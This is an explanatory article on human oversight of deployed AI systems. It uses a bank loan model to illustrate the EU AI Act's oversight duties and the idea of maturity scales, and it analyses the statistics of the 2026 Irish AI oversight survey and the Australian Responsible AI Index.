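# Human oversight of deployed AI systems in organisations: minimal and mature practice, and how it is measured

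## What human oversight of a deployed AI system is

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the work people do to watch the system in use, judge its output, and correct, override or stop it when it goes wrong. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies now use AI systems to score borrowers, read scans, rank job applicants and answer letters. These systems make errors, including some their developers did not foresee, and oversight is one way organisations try to keep those errors from doing harm. Under European law, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work is a deployer, whether or not it built the system.

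Deployers differ widely in how much they oversee their AI systems. One may have a written policy but nobody with the time to apply it, while another has trained reviewers, a log of every correction and a rehearsed procedure for switching the system off. Researchers, consultancies, industry bodies and auditors have tried to place organisations on a scale between the two, often using words such as "minimal" for one end and "mature" for the other. These words have no settled meaning, and different instruments score quite different things. A 2026 Irish survey, for example, counted oversight mechanisms, such as human review of decisions, testing before deployment or a written policy, and classed organisations with none or one as minimal.

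### A working definition

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) defines human oversight of AI as people monitoring a task that an AI system supports and intervening in it, typically while the system is running, to reduce its risks sufficiently. The report came out of a week-long seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Dagstuhl, Germany, in the summer of 2025. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) later gave a longer working definition, in which oversight is a deliberate human activity that concerns the use of an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgement, an established criterion or a legal rule calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

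Oversight is "deliberate" only once the organisation has given someone the job and trained them for it, so a clerk who happens to spot an absurd output is not exercising oversight in this sense. "Sufficiently" is harder to define because somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and the seminar's working group on law thought that legal criteria alone were not enough to decide this.

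The definition is narrower than AI governance, the usual name for everything an organisation does to direct its use of AI, such as policies, ethics committees, rules on what data a system may use, and contracts with vendors. A committee can approve a policy without anyone looking at the system's outputs. The Dagstuhl group that worked on concepts held that training, design and organisational conditions are not themselves oversight, although oversight will not be effective without them. Some instruments that measure oversight nevertheless count a written policy as a mechanism alongside human review. That is defensible because a policy is easy to observe, but a high count may then reflect the conditions for oversight more than the oversight itself.

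Automatic monitoring alone falls just outside the definition. Software can record every output, plot error rates on a dashboard and send an alarm when inputs look unfamiliar, but Gaube and colleagues treat such technology as an optional part of an oversight arrangement and people as a necessary one. An alarm sent to a mailbox nobody reads is not human oversight. An automatic cut-off that halts a system with nobody involved may be a useful safeguard, but strictly it is not human oversight either.

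Overseers must also be able to do the job. Langer and colleagues list four conditions for this: epistemic access (they can find out what they need to know about the system and the situation), causal power (they can change what happens), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who understands that an output is wrong but cannot change it has epistemic access but lacks causal power.

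### Where people can act: a bank's loan model

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen applications for personal loans. The model estimates how likely the applicant is to default, based on income, credit history and the purpose of the loan, and recommends a refusal when the estimate passes a threshold. In one month, 10,000 people apply and the model recommends refusing 2,000.

People can act before the model screens anyone, by deciding whether to use it. A credit risk committee, for example, decides which loans the model may screen, where to set the threshold, who may overrule a recommendation and what would justify withdrawing the model. Analysts then test the model on past applications by comparing its estimates with what the borrowers went on to do. Lenders know that this test is incomplete, because the bank can see how approved borrowers behaved but never learns whether the people it turned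 away would have repaid. Approval and testing both happen before use, so they sit at the edge of the Dagstuhl definition, which is mainly about the running system. They still affect oversight during use, since a loan officer cannot override the model if the committee never gave officers that power.

Once the model is in service, people can review individual decisions. In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer may have to read the file and agree before any refusal goes out. The officer may know of circumstances that the model handles badly. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives a recent change of job and temporary hardship as examples. In human-on-the-loop oversight, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The model sends out its own lending decisions, and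 an analyst monitors them and steps in when one looks wrong.

Human-in-the-loop oversight is stricter on paper than human-on-the-loop oversight, but its effect depends partly on how much time reviewers have for each file. If two officers do nothing but review 2,000 refusals over twenty eight-hour working days, they have a little under ten minutes per file. If the bank grows tenfold and keeps the same two officers, they have less than one minute per file and may well end up approving whatever appears on the screen. An analyst on the loop with good alerts, real authority and enough time to investigate fifty doubtful cases properly could conceivably catch more errors.

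The labels also shift from one author to the next, and sometimes within one paper. The European Commission's expert group on AI named a further approach, human-in-command, in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve it for the highest risks. Under this approach, a person has the final say over decisions and controls when and how the organisation uses the system. They grade risk by combining the weight that the system's output carries in a decision with the consequences of getting the decision wrong. Lending ranks high on both, so in their worked example the loan officer is "in command". Elsewhere in the paper, they write that credit approval typically calls for a human in the loop. The officer does much the same work under either name. An assessor therefore learns little from a bank's report that it has a "human in the loop" without also knowing what that person sees and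 is allowed to change.

Some errors cannot be seen in any single file. If the model refuses self-employed applicants twice as often as it should, each refusal may still look reasonable to the loan officer who reads it, and only a comparison across hundreds of cases will reveal the fault. Monitoring such patterns is a separate job, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight to distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. The people who do it review data from days or weeks of decisions, and they can make changes that a loan officer cannot, such as retraining the model or redesigning the work around it. Gaube and colleagues add a compliance layer, where someone responsible for legal and contractual obligations can insist on changes.

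Escalation connects these layers. Suppose a supplier changes the format of its income data, and the model starts to read some annual salaries as monthly and some monthly salaries as annual. A loan officer notices three absurd refusals in a morning. She can overturn those three, but more will follow until she reports the fault to somebody who can repair the data feed and that person takes the report seriously. Escalation is weak in many organisations, or at least easy to neglect. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between the two.

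The last resort is to stop the model. Standing still is a fairly obvious safe state for a train, but decision systems often have no obvious equivalent, and the Dagstuhl group that discussed hiring platforms listed the meaning of a "safe state" among its open problems. A bank that switches off its loan model still has applicants waiting. Unless it has an older scorecard to fall back on, or enough staff to decide by hand, it will be under strong pressure to leave a faulty model running.

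### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires parts of this oversight for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use, so the bank's model would be high-risk.

Article 14 is mainly about what the provider, the company that develops the system, has to make possible. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must supply it in such a way that the overseers are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

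- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide against using the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

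The provider may build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The Article sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. For a loan model, the Article sets no number of reviewers, no minimum time per file and no share of errors that reviewers must catch.

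The European Commission's text of *Article 26* obliges the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The bank must also monitor the system in operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Within those limits, it may decide how to organise its own staff. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires. Complying with that law's rules on internal governance also fulfils their monitoring duty under the Act, but not their duty to appoint competent people with authority.

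Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar who spoke at the Dagstuhl seminar, observed that the Act's idea of oversight is much narrower than the general one. It covers only human involvement that takes place while an AI system is in use and comes with the power to intervene.

As of December 2026, neither Article binds the bank. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that July EU legislators postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product safety law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies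 missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Some systems will stay outside the rules even after December 2027. A system is exempt until its design changes significantly if one of the same type and model was lawfully on the EU market or in service before the start date. A bank that introduces its loan model in 2026 and leaves the design unchanged may not have to meet Article 26 for years. A general duty on AI literacy already applies, but the amendment softened that too. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. European surveys from 2026 therefore describe oversight that organisations set up ahead of the high-risk rules or for their own reasons.

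### Where maturity models come from

Grading organisations by maturity is much older than the Act and became widespread through software. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense wanted a way to judge software contractors before signing with them, because the software it bought too often arrived late, over budget or full of faults. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Watts Humphrey led the work, released an outline and a questionnaire in 1987 and the full Capability Maturity Model for software in 1991.

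The model has five levels. At the initial level, work is ad hoc and success depends on individual effort. At the repeatable level, an organisation manages its projects well enough to repeat earlier successes on similar ones. At the defined level, it has a standard process for all its projects. At the managed level, it measures the process and the product, and at the optimising level it uses those measurements to keep improving. The levels are cumulative, so a firm that measures superbly but plans its projects chaotically gets no credit for its measurement.

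A maturity level is meant to predict how a firm's future projects will go. A firm at the initial level can write excellent software if it has excellent programmers, but nobody can count on it doing so again. At higher levels, results should depend less on who does the work. An oversight scale for the bank would follow the same principle. At the lowest level, a conscientious officer would reread refusals when she had time, and the checks would end when she left the bank. At higher levels, review would be part of several people's jobs, the bank would log every override, and analysts would use the log to find out where the model goes wrong.

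Maturity levels don't carry over from software to AI oversight as well as they seem to, though. Software buyers could check whether a contractor's level predicted measurable results, such as delivery dates and defects. A deployer that does not count the errors its overseers catch has no comparable check, and can only assume that the orderly processes behind a high maturity level lead to fewer harms. Formal appraisals under the software model also relied on trained teams who read documents and interviewed staff, whereas several of the AI maturity models that borrow its levels rely on self-assessment, in which an organisation or team rates itself without outside checking of evidence.

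### Existence, operation and effect

An assessment of oversight can measure whether a mechanism exists, whether people use it, or whether it works. Each requires different evidence, and similar scores may measure any of the three.

The existence of oversight is the easiest to establish. The bank has a rule that an officer reviews every refusal, it has named the officer, and the software has an override button. A document or a manager's answer is enough to confirm all three. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams who point to an organisational chart as proof that they meet the oversight duty in Article 26. A chart shows that a post exists, but not whether the person in it has the required training and authority or has ever reviewed anything.

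To learn how oversight works in practice, an assessor has to look at records of what people did, such as log timestamps, a sample of files, and the notes officers left when they disagreed with the model. A bank's oversight can fail in practice even if its rulebook is impeccable. Staff can also do more than the rulebook requires, for example by carefully checking refusals out of habit, and a survey of formal mechanisms will miss those checks.

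The Dagstuhl definition is ultimately about effect, which needs a different kind of evidence from existence and operation. Suppose that 100 of the model's 2,000 refusals are errors, because those applicants would have repaid. The officers review all 2,000 files and reverse 60 refusals, of which 25 were errors and 35 were correct. The catch rate, the share of an AI system's errors that overseers detect and correct before harm follows, is therefore 25 per cent. Although the bank has a perfect record on existence and operation, 75 people still go without a loan that they would have repaid, and the bank has made 35 loans that it should have refused.

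Gaube and colleagues help explain how diligent review can achieve so little. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a feasible way to do so. An officer who sees a risk score without reasons lacks information, and one whose manager counts files per hour has a motive not to look for it, but in either case the log will contain 2,000 completed reviews.

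The metrics that Langer and colleagues collected from the seminar's evaluation group can serve all three purposes. Documentation is evidence that oversight exists, adherence to protocols helps to show whether it operates, and a comparison of the system's performance with and without oversight helps to show its effect. This comparison is difficult in lending because the bank does not know which 100 refusals were wrong. It could lend to a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse and see who repays, or plant files with known faults among the real ones and see whether the officers notice. The override rate, 3 per cent in this example, is no substitute for these tests, because a low rate is to be expected both when officers are checking an excellent model and when they have stopped reading the files.

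Assessors probably choose what to measure largely according to the time and effort it takes. A questionnaire can gather evidence that oversight exists from hundreds of organisations within weeks. To check whether oversight operates, someone has to gain access to one organisation's records and read them. To check whether it has an effect, someone usually has to run a test with known right answers.

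## The Irish survey of 2026: counting oversight mechanisms

Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy in Ireland 2026* (2026) counted the AI oversight mechanisms reported by 250 organisations in the Republic of Ireland. Researchers at Trinity's business school, working with Microsoft Ireland, gave each organisation one point per mechanism, up to five, and sorted the totals into minimal, moderate and mature oversight. Just over half of the organisations scored as minimal and about one in fifteen as mature. The researchers called this a worrying trend, although they had no earlier count to compare it with.

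### Who answered

The market research agency 3GEM carried out the fieldwork between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Microsoft (2026), which announced the results in April 2026. Trinity designed the questionnaire, analysed the data and wrote the report. The respondents were senior decision-makers, and Microsoft's *Northern Ireland Leading in AI Adoption, Confidence & Early Commercial Impact* (2026) lists chief executives, finance and technology chiefs, directors and business owners among them. That release also covers 50 organisations in Northern Ireland, which are not included in the oversight figures.

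The Trinity researchers describe their data as representative, but they give no response rate and do not explain how 3GEM found the 250 leaders. The trade association ESOMAR lists online panels among 3GEM's services, so the respondents may have been people who had signed up to take surveys. Leaders who join panels could differ from those who don't, and a margin of error does not account for such differences.

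The sample is not representative of the Irish economy. Of the organisations surveyed, about 37 per cent had 250 or more employees, 39 per cent were in the public sector, and 38.8 per cent were actively using AI tools. *Artificial Intelligence*, a release from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, puts AI use among Irish enterprises much lower, at 20.2 per cent overall in 2025, with 57.7 per cent for large enterprises, 28.6 per cent for medium ones and 17.2 per cent for small ones.

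Size explains much of the gap. If 37 per cent of a sample were large enterprises and the rest were small or medium ones, the official rates would put AI use across the whole sample at between 32 and 39 per cent. This is a rough check, because the official figures cover enterprises and the survey includes many public bodies, but it suggests that the respondents did not wildly overstate their use of AI. The results describe a group of fairly large organisations and do not represent the typical Irish business, which is small and probably uses no AI.

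### Five mechanisms, three bands

The respondents reported the five mechanisms at these rates:

- human oversight of important AI decisions: 46.4 per cent (116 organisations);
- testing of AI tools before deployment: 42.4 per cent (106);
- monitoring of AI usage: 32.4 per cent (81);
- documentation of how AI systems work: 31.6 per cent (79);
- formal policies or guidelines: 24.8 per cent (62).

Another ten respondents, or 4 per cent, were not sure. Trinity classes oversight as minimal if an organisation has none or one of the five mechanisms, moderate if it has two or three, and mature if it has four or five. By this rule, 132 organisations (52.8 per cent) had minimal oversight, 101 (40.4 per cent) had moderate oversight and 17 (6.8 per cent) had mature oversight.

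The minimal band mixes organisations that do nothing, organisations that do one thing, and organisations whose respondent did not know. Trinity does not publish the split, but the totals limit what it can be. Respondents reported 444 mechanisms. The 17 mature organisations can account for at most five each, or 85, and the 101 moderate ones for at most three each, or 303. That leaves at least 56 mechanisms in the minimal band, where each organisation has at most one, so "minimal oversight" does not mean "no oversight" for at least 56 organisations. At most 76 organisations reported nothing, and at least 174 of the 250 (70 per cent) had at least one mechanism.

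### What 250 answers can support

The mature share is based on seventeen organisations, too few for a precise national estimate. Even if 3GEM had drawn its sample at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share would run from about 4 to 11 per cent. The interval for the minimal share would run from about 47 to 59 per cent, so either most organisations or slightly fewer than half could have minimal oversight. The data do show fairly clearly that few organisations report four or more mechanisms.

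The comparison by size is weaker. Trinity found minimal oversight at 61 per cent of large organisations and 51 per cent of smaller ones, which is surprising, since large organisations have compliance departments and more money to spend on them. But the large group has only 51 members, 31 of them in the minimal band, against 101 of 199 in the smaller group. The difference is 10 percentage points. If size made no difference, samples of 51 and 199 would still differ by chance, with a standard error of

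√(0.528 × 0.472 × (1/51 + 1/199)) ≈ 0.078,

or 7.8 points. The observed gap is about 1.3 standard errors (z ≈ 1.3), and a gap at least that large in one direction or the other would turn up about one time in five by luck alone. The data fit anything from large organisations doing 5 points better to their doing 25 points worse. The mature shares, 6 per cent of large organisations and 7 per cent of smaller ones, rest on three organisations and fourteen.

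The comparison also defines "large" unusually, as having a turnover of at least €40 million. Only 51 organisations reached that threshold, although 93 had 250 or more employees, so at least 42 organisations with 250 or more staff count as small. Some of these may be public bodies, for which turnover is a poor measure of size. The figures support little more than Trinity's own conclusion that oversight "does not increase consistently with organisation size", and they do not show that large firms are worse at it.

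### Do the mechanisms come together?

The word "mature" suggests that an organisation has deliberately built a system of oversight in which testing, monitoring and review support one another. But an organisation could also reach four mechanisms because different departments adopted them for their own reasons. One way to tell these cases apart is to calculate how many organisations would fall in each band if the five mechanisms were adopted independently.

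Suppose, then, that each organisation has a 46.4 per cent chance of human oversight, a 42.4 per cent chance of testing, and so on down the list, and that having one mechanism makes no other more or less likely. The chance of having none is the product of the chances of lacking each:

0.536 × 0.576 × 0.676 × 0.684 × 0.752 ≈ 0.107.

The chance of having exactly one is the sum of five cases. For human oversight alone, 0.464 replaces 0.536 in the product, which gives 0.093. The same step for the other four gives

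0.093 + 0.079 + 0.051 + 0.050 + 0.035 = 0.308.

These add up to 0.416, so about 42 per cent of organisations would be minimal. The chance of having all five mechanisms is 0.464 × 0.424 × 0.324 × 0.316 × 0.248 ≈ 0.005, and the chance of having exactly four is 0.049, so about 5 per cent would be mature.

| Band | Mechanisms | Survey | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–1 | 132 (52.8%) | 104 (41.6%) |
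| Moderate | 2–3 | 101 (40.4%) | 133 (53.0%) |
| Mature | 4–5 | 17 (6.8%) | 13 (5.4%) |

The mature band contains seventeen organisations, where thirteen would be expected by coincidence. The difference is well within chance, so the count is little evidence of a distinct group that has built oversight as a system, though such organisations may exist.

The minimal band, however, has 28 more organisations than expected if the mechanisms were independent, a gap of about 3.6 standard errors, and the moderate band is correspondingly smaller. Organisations that lack one mechanism tend to lack the others too. Perhaps they have nobody responsible for overseeing AI, while organisations that appoint someone soon adopt two or three mechanisms. Another possible explanation is that some busy executives ticked one box and moved on, which would produce the same surplus. The published figures cannot distinguish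 between these explanations.

### What a tick stands for

The survey's oversight question can be checked against another of its questions, in which 109 organisations (43.6 per cent of respondents) reported having a formal AI policy. Only 62 organisations reported formal policies or guidelines as an oversight mechanism, although that option should have been easier to choose because it also covered guidelines. The oversight count therefore excludes at least 47 organisations that have a formal policy.

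The form of the question may be partly responsible. Trinity's coding rules search each answer for phrases such as "Testing AI tools", which suggests that respondents picked from a list of options. People tend to under-report on such lists. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only 'Select Some That Apply'* describes a 2018 experiment that asked 4,581 American adults about unpleasant experiences, such as losing a job or being overcharged by a mechanic. A randomly chosen half ticked items on a list, and the other half answered yes or no to each item. The yes/no questions produced rates 8 percentage points higher on average. The size of the effect varies, though, and MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* cites differences from almost nothing up to 24 per cent.

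Pew reasonably treated the higher rates as more accurate, because few people invent a bankruptcy or an addiction. The same reasoning does not apply to oversight, because a chief executive may be glad to claim human review of AI decisions. A tick list probably understates the use of oversight mechanisms, while a series of yes/no questions might overstate it. Pew found that the order of the items hardly changed with the format, so the ranking of the five Irish mechanisms may be more reliable than the figures themselves.

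Many respondents may also not think of a policy as oversight. An AI policy may cover little more than which chatbots staff can use and what data they must keep out of them. A director who left the box empty for that reason made much the same distinction as the Dagstuhl group, which treated such arrangements as conditions for oversight rather than oversight itself.

The missing ticks could matter a good deal, because the bands are only two mechanisms wide and one more tick can move an organisation up a level. If all 47 of those organisations had exactly one other mechanism, counting their policies would move them into the moderate band and reduce the minimal share from 52.8 to 34 per cent. If all 47 had exactly three, the mature share would rise from 6.8 to about 26 per cent. Both cases are extreme, and the true figures are presumably closer to the published ones.

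A further problem is that many organisations in the sample had little to oversee. Only 63 per cent had AI in use or on trial. Of the other 92, 72 planned to introduce it within 18 months and 20 had no timeline. The Trinity researchers do not say whether the oversight figures include these 92 organisations, but they must, because every rate matches a whole number of organisations out of 250, while 46.4 per cent does not match a whole number out of the 158 with AI in use or on trial.

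The researchers also cannot have scored all 92 organisations without AI in use or on trial as zero, since at most 76 organisations reported no mechanism. At least 16 of the 92 must therefore have claimed some form of oversight. They may have written a policy in advance, or had in mind the free public tools that staff use on their own initiative, a practice that 82 per cent of respondents reported in their organisation. Still, an organisation with no AI system is likely to report fewer mechanisms than one that depends on several, and it is a little unfair to call its oversight "minimal" when it has no system to oversee. If all 92 fell in the minimal band, only 40 of the 158 organisations with AI in use or on trial, or 25 per cent, would be minimal. The real share is probably between 25 and 52.8 per cent.

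The count also gives all five items equal weight. If the bank from the previous section had an officer read every refusal carefully but used no other mechanism, it would fall in the minimal band. A rival that tested its model once before launch, filed a description of it, adopted a policy and tracked how often staff open the software would have four mechanisms and be classed as mature, even if nobody there ever looked at a decision. Only the first item on the list clearly describes human oversight in the Dagstuhl sense, and "monitoring of AI usage" could mean checking the system for errors or watching employees. Weighted scoring, which the Australian Responsible AI Index uses, is one response to this problem, but somebody then has to justify the weights.

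The count also relies on a self-assessment by one senior leader in each organisation, who may never have seen the log of overrides, if there is one. When these leaders judged their AI directly, 78.8 per cent called it responsible and trustworthy. At least 79 organisations, nearly a third of the sample, must therefore have minimal oversight by the count and leaders who consider their AI trustworthy. Some of these leaders may be right, because a firm that uses AI only to summarise its meetings may need no more than one check. The survey did not cover what each system was for or how much harm its errors could do, so the count cannot distinguish that firm from a careless lender.

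### What a count does well

Simple counts are an established way to study companies. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2001), in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, measured how far a firm's rules protected its managers against its shareholders. They listed 24 provisions, such as the "poison pills" that deter hostile takeovers, and gave each of about 1,500 firms one point for every provision that restricted shareholders' rights. They recorded each provision as present or absent, even when firms had it in stronger and weaker forms. They acknowledged that this sacrificed precision and ignored the relative importance of the provisions, but defended it as "transparent and easily reproducible".

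Their index was crude but informative. Over the 1990s, shares in the lowest-scoring firms beat those in the highest-scoring firms by 8.5 per cent a year, after adjustment for differences in investment style. The provisions also tended to occur together, with 199 of the 276 possible pairs positively correlated. The economists could be fairly confident that this clustering was real because their data came mostly from bylaws, charters and company filings, but a survey of executives doesn't justify the same confidence.

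*What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, a later paper by Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, compared the 24 provisions and proposed an index of only six. *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, by Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, found that the link between governance and share returns held from 1991 to 1999 but not from 2000 to 2008. An equal-weighted count can measure something real, but researchers learned which items mattered, and for how long, only because they had an outcome to test the index against.

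The Irish survey has no such outcome for oversight, because it did not measure how many errors the AI systems made or how many of them were caught. Its closest measure compares productivity gains in organisations with and without a formal AI policy, but productivity is a poor stand-in for harm avoided, and the published comparison is misleading. Trinity College Dublin put the share reporting moderate or significant gains at 29.6 per cent for organisations with a policy and 2.8 per cent for those without one, a ratio of about ten, which Microsoft repeated in its announcement. But those percentages are shares of the whole sample, in which far more organisations had a policy than had none. Of the 109 organisations with a policy, 74 (68 per cent) reported such gains, compared with 7 of the 33 (21 per cent) that had no policy and no work under way on one. The ratio is therefore about three, and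 even that does not show that policies raise productivity, because organisations that take AI seriously may well both write a policy and get more out of the tools.

Counting still has advantages over more elaborate methods. One question, answered in under a minute, covered 250 organisations without anyone having to visit them. Readers can also check the results. Because Trinity published the rates, the bands and the coding rule, anyone can recalculate the intervals, test the size comparison and discover the problem with policies. Readers can't make such checks when a consultancy reports only a single maturity score from a private formula.

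A count is also easy to repeat, so the survey may become more useful over time. Trinity College Dublin's *The AI Economy in Ireland 2025* (2025) has no count of oversight mechanisms, so the 2026 figures are a starting point. If next year's researchers asked the same question and applied the same rule, many of the faults described above would matter less, since a question that under-reports policies every year can still show whether they are spreading. The researchers would need to keep the mix of organisations steady, because organisations with more than 250 employees went from a majority in the 2025 edition to a minority in 2026. They would also need either a larger sample or time for larger changes to appear. With 250 organisations each time, the mature share would have to rise from 6.8 to about 12 per cent, or the minimal share fall by about 9 percentage points, before they could rule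 out chance.

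## The Australian Responsible AI Index: scoring 45 practices

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* scores organisations out of 100 on 45 practices, compared with five in the Irish survey. Fifth Quadrant, a market research company, has run the index since 2021, and the Australian government's National AI Centre sponsors it. Organisations averaged 43 in the 2025 edition, the fourth and latest, and 17 per cent fell into the lowest of four bands, which the company associates with "minimal oversight".

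Unlike a plain count, the index gives an organisation points for practices it only plans to introduce. It also averages scores across five areas, so a high score in one can offset a low score in another.

### Who answered

The company surveyed 418 people online in April and early May 2025. They came from a specialist business panel and either ran their organisation's AI strategy or had significant influence over it. Every organisation had at least 20 employees. 84 per cent already used AI and the other 16 per cent were introducing it, so, unlike in the Irish survey, few lacked a system to oversee. Like the Irish sample, this one leaned towards larger organisations, with 54 per cent having 250 or more staff.

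Many of the respondents were technology chiefs, general managers or heads of analytics. They probably know their systems better than a chief executive does, but they were reporting on their own work, and one result suggests that some overstated what they do. The most common of the 45 practices, at 49 per cent, was keeping comprehensive documentation of the AI development process, including data sources and model architecture. Yet only 34 per cent of organisations built AI systems themselves and 18 per cent hired a software company to build them, so at most 52 per cent had a development process to document. Either nearly all of those organisations keep comprehensive records, or some respondents counted documentation for systems they had bought.

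### From answers to a score

The practices fall into five dimensions of unequal length: accountability and oversight (13 practices), safety and resilience (11), transparency (8), fairness (7), and explainability and contestability (6). An organisation gets 2 points for a practice it has in place, 1 point for one it plans to introduce, and nothing otherwise. Fifth Quadrant then rescales each dimension to a maximum of 20 and adds up the five results. If an organisation has *a* of a dimension's *n* practices in place and plans *p* more, its score for that dimension is

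20 × (2*a* + *p*) / 2*n*.

Suppose a bank has five of the 13 accountability and oversight practices in place: an AI risk committee, written guidelines, training, designated roles and impact assessments. It plans four more and has no plans for the other four. It earns two points for each practice in place and one for each planned, which gives it 14 of a possible 26. Its score for the dimension is 20 × 14/26 ≈ 10.8. If it did equally well in the other four dimensions, its total would be 54.

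Rescaling also gives each practice a weight that depends only on how many others share its dimension. A practice adds 3.3 points to the total if it belongs to explainability and contestability, but 1.5 if it belongs to accountability and oversight. Material that explains how a model reaches its decisions therefore counts more than twice as much as a committee that can stop the organisation using the model. Two of the 45 practices are directly about human oversight. Both appear to belong to the dimension with the most practices, so an organisation with neither could still score 97.

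### Credit for plans

An organisation that has none of the 45 practices in place but plans to introduce all of them gets half the available points, scoring 10 in each of the five dimensions for a total of 50. That puts it in the second-highest band, which starts at 50. The company describes organisations in that band as "actively implementing responsible AI with solid frameworks". An organisation that has 22 practices in place, spread evenly across the dimensions, and plans no others would score about 49, one band lower.

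Few respondents can have planned every practice and implemented none, but plans still make up a noticeable part of real scores. The last column of this table gives the average number of practices in place as a percentage of 45, which is the score a plain count would produce.

| Band | Score | Organisations | Change since 2024 (points) | Mean score | Practices in place | Plain count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
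| Emerging | 0–24 | 17% | +1 | 16 | 4–5 | 10% |
| Developing | 25–49 | 48% | 0 | 37 | 11–12 | 26% |
| Implementing | 50–69 | 23% | −5 | 57 | 18–19 | 41% |
| Leading | 70–100 | 12% | +4 | 81 | 32–33 | 72% |

The average organisation had 14.4 of the 45 practices in place, or 32 per cent, based on the sum of the published rates for each practice. Its index score was 43. The unequal weights change the average by only about a point, so roughly ten of the 43 points are credit for planned practices. The typical "Implementing" organisation has fewer than half the practices in place and would probably drop into the band below without that credit.

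Giving a planned practice half the credit of an existing one would be fair if organisations carried out about half of their plans. The previous edition, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), allows a rough test. It reports a similar survey of 413 organisations from about a year earlier and defines a planned practice as one due within 12 months. In 2024, 23 per cent of organisations had oversight measures suited to self-learning or autonomous systems, and another 20 per cent planned them. If organisations had carried out half of those plans, the 2025 figure would have been about 33 per cent, but it was again 23 per cent.

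The other practices did little better. The 2024 edition listed 12 practices under accountability and oversight. On average, 26 per cent of organisations had each one in place and 19 per cent planned it. A year later, the average in place for the same 12 was 28 per cent. This doesn't prove that the planners gave up, because each edition surveys a new sample and organisations new to AI could have lowered the later average. But they would have to have lowered it a lot to hide the progress if most of the plans had been carried out. A plan shows that somebody has noticed the gap, but giving it half credit looks too generous.

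### What changed and what did not

The mean score fell from 44 to 43, which is not evidence of a decline. Scores have a standard deviation of about 20, judging by the bands, so two random samples of this size would differ by a point or more about half the time even if nothing had changed. The company also lengthened its list from 38 practices to 45 to match a new government standard. A plain count rose slightly, from 31 to 32 per cent of the listed practices.

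The "Leading" band grew from 8 to 12 per cent, or from 33 organisations to 50. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eighteen, and the new list could also account for some of the growth.

Differences within the 2025 sample are clearer. Organisations with 1,000 or more employees averaged 47, while those with 20 to 99 averaged 40, a modest difference of about 16 practices compared with 13. The gap was larger between organisations that had used AI for at least four years, which averaged 54, and newer users, which averaged 42.

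Accountability and oversight was the weakest dimension, at 7 out of 20. Safety and resilience scored 8, fairness and transparency 9 each, and explainability and contestability 10.

The company has since turned the index into an online self-assessment tool, and Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports results from the nearly 250 organisations that used it. They averaged 44, close to the survey's 43, but their scores were more spread out. Among the tool's users, 31 per cent were "Emerging" and 21 per cent "Leading", against 17 and 12 per cent in the survey, and these larger groups at each end balanced each other in the average. The weakest dimension was also different, with fairness scoring 7 and the other four 9 or 10. The company took the similar averages as a sign that the result fairly reflects the national picture, but these organisations chose to take the test,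 so they are a poor guide to the country as a whole.

### How large is the confidence gap?

In the 2025 survey, respondents also rated their organisation's performance from 0 to 10. For human oversight, they rated a statement about whether "human control or intervention mechanisms are effectively integrated" to deal with errors and unintended consequences. Fifty-eight per cent gave their organisation 8 or more.

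Fifth Quadrant compared this with the 23 per cent that had oversight measures suited to autonomous systems, and reported a gap of 35 percentage points. It made the same comparison for eight other "guardrails", as Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 calls its recommendations, and human oversight had the largest gap. Fifth Quadrant's press release *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025) described the same 23 per cent as having "fully implemented human oversight".

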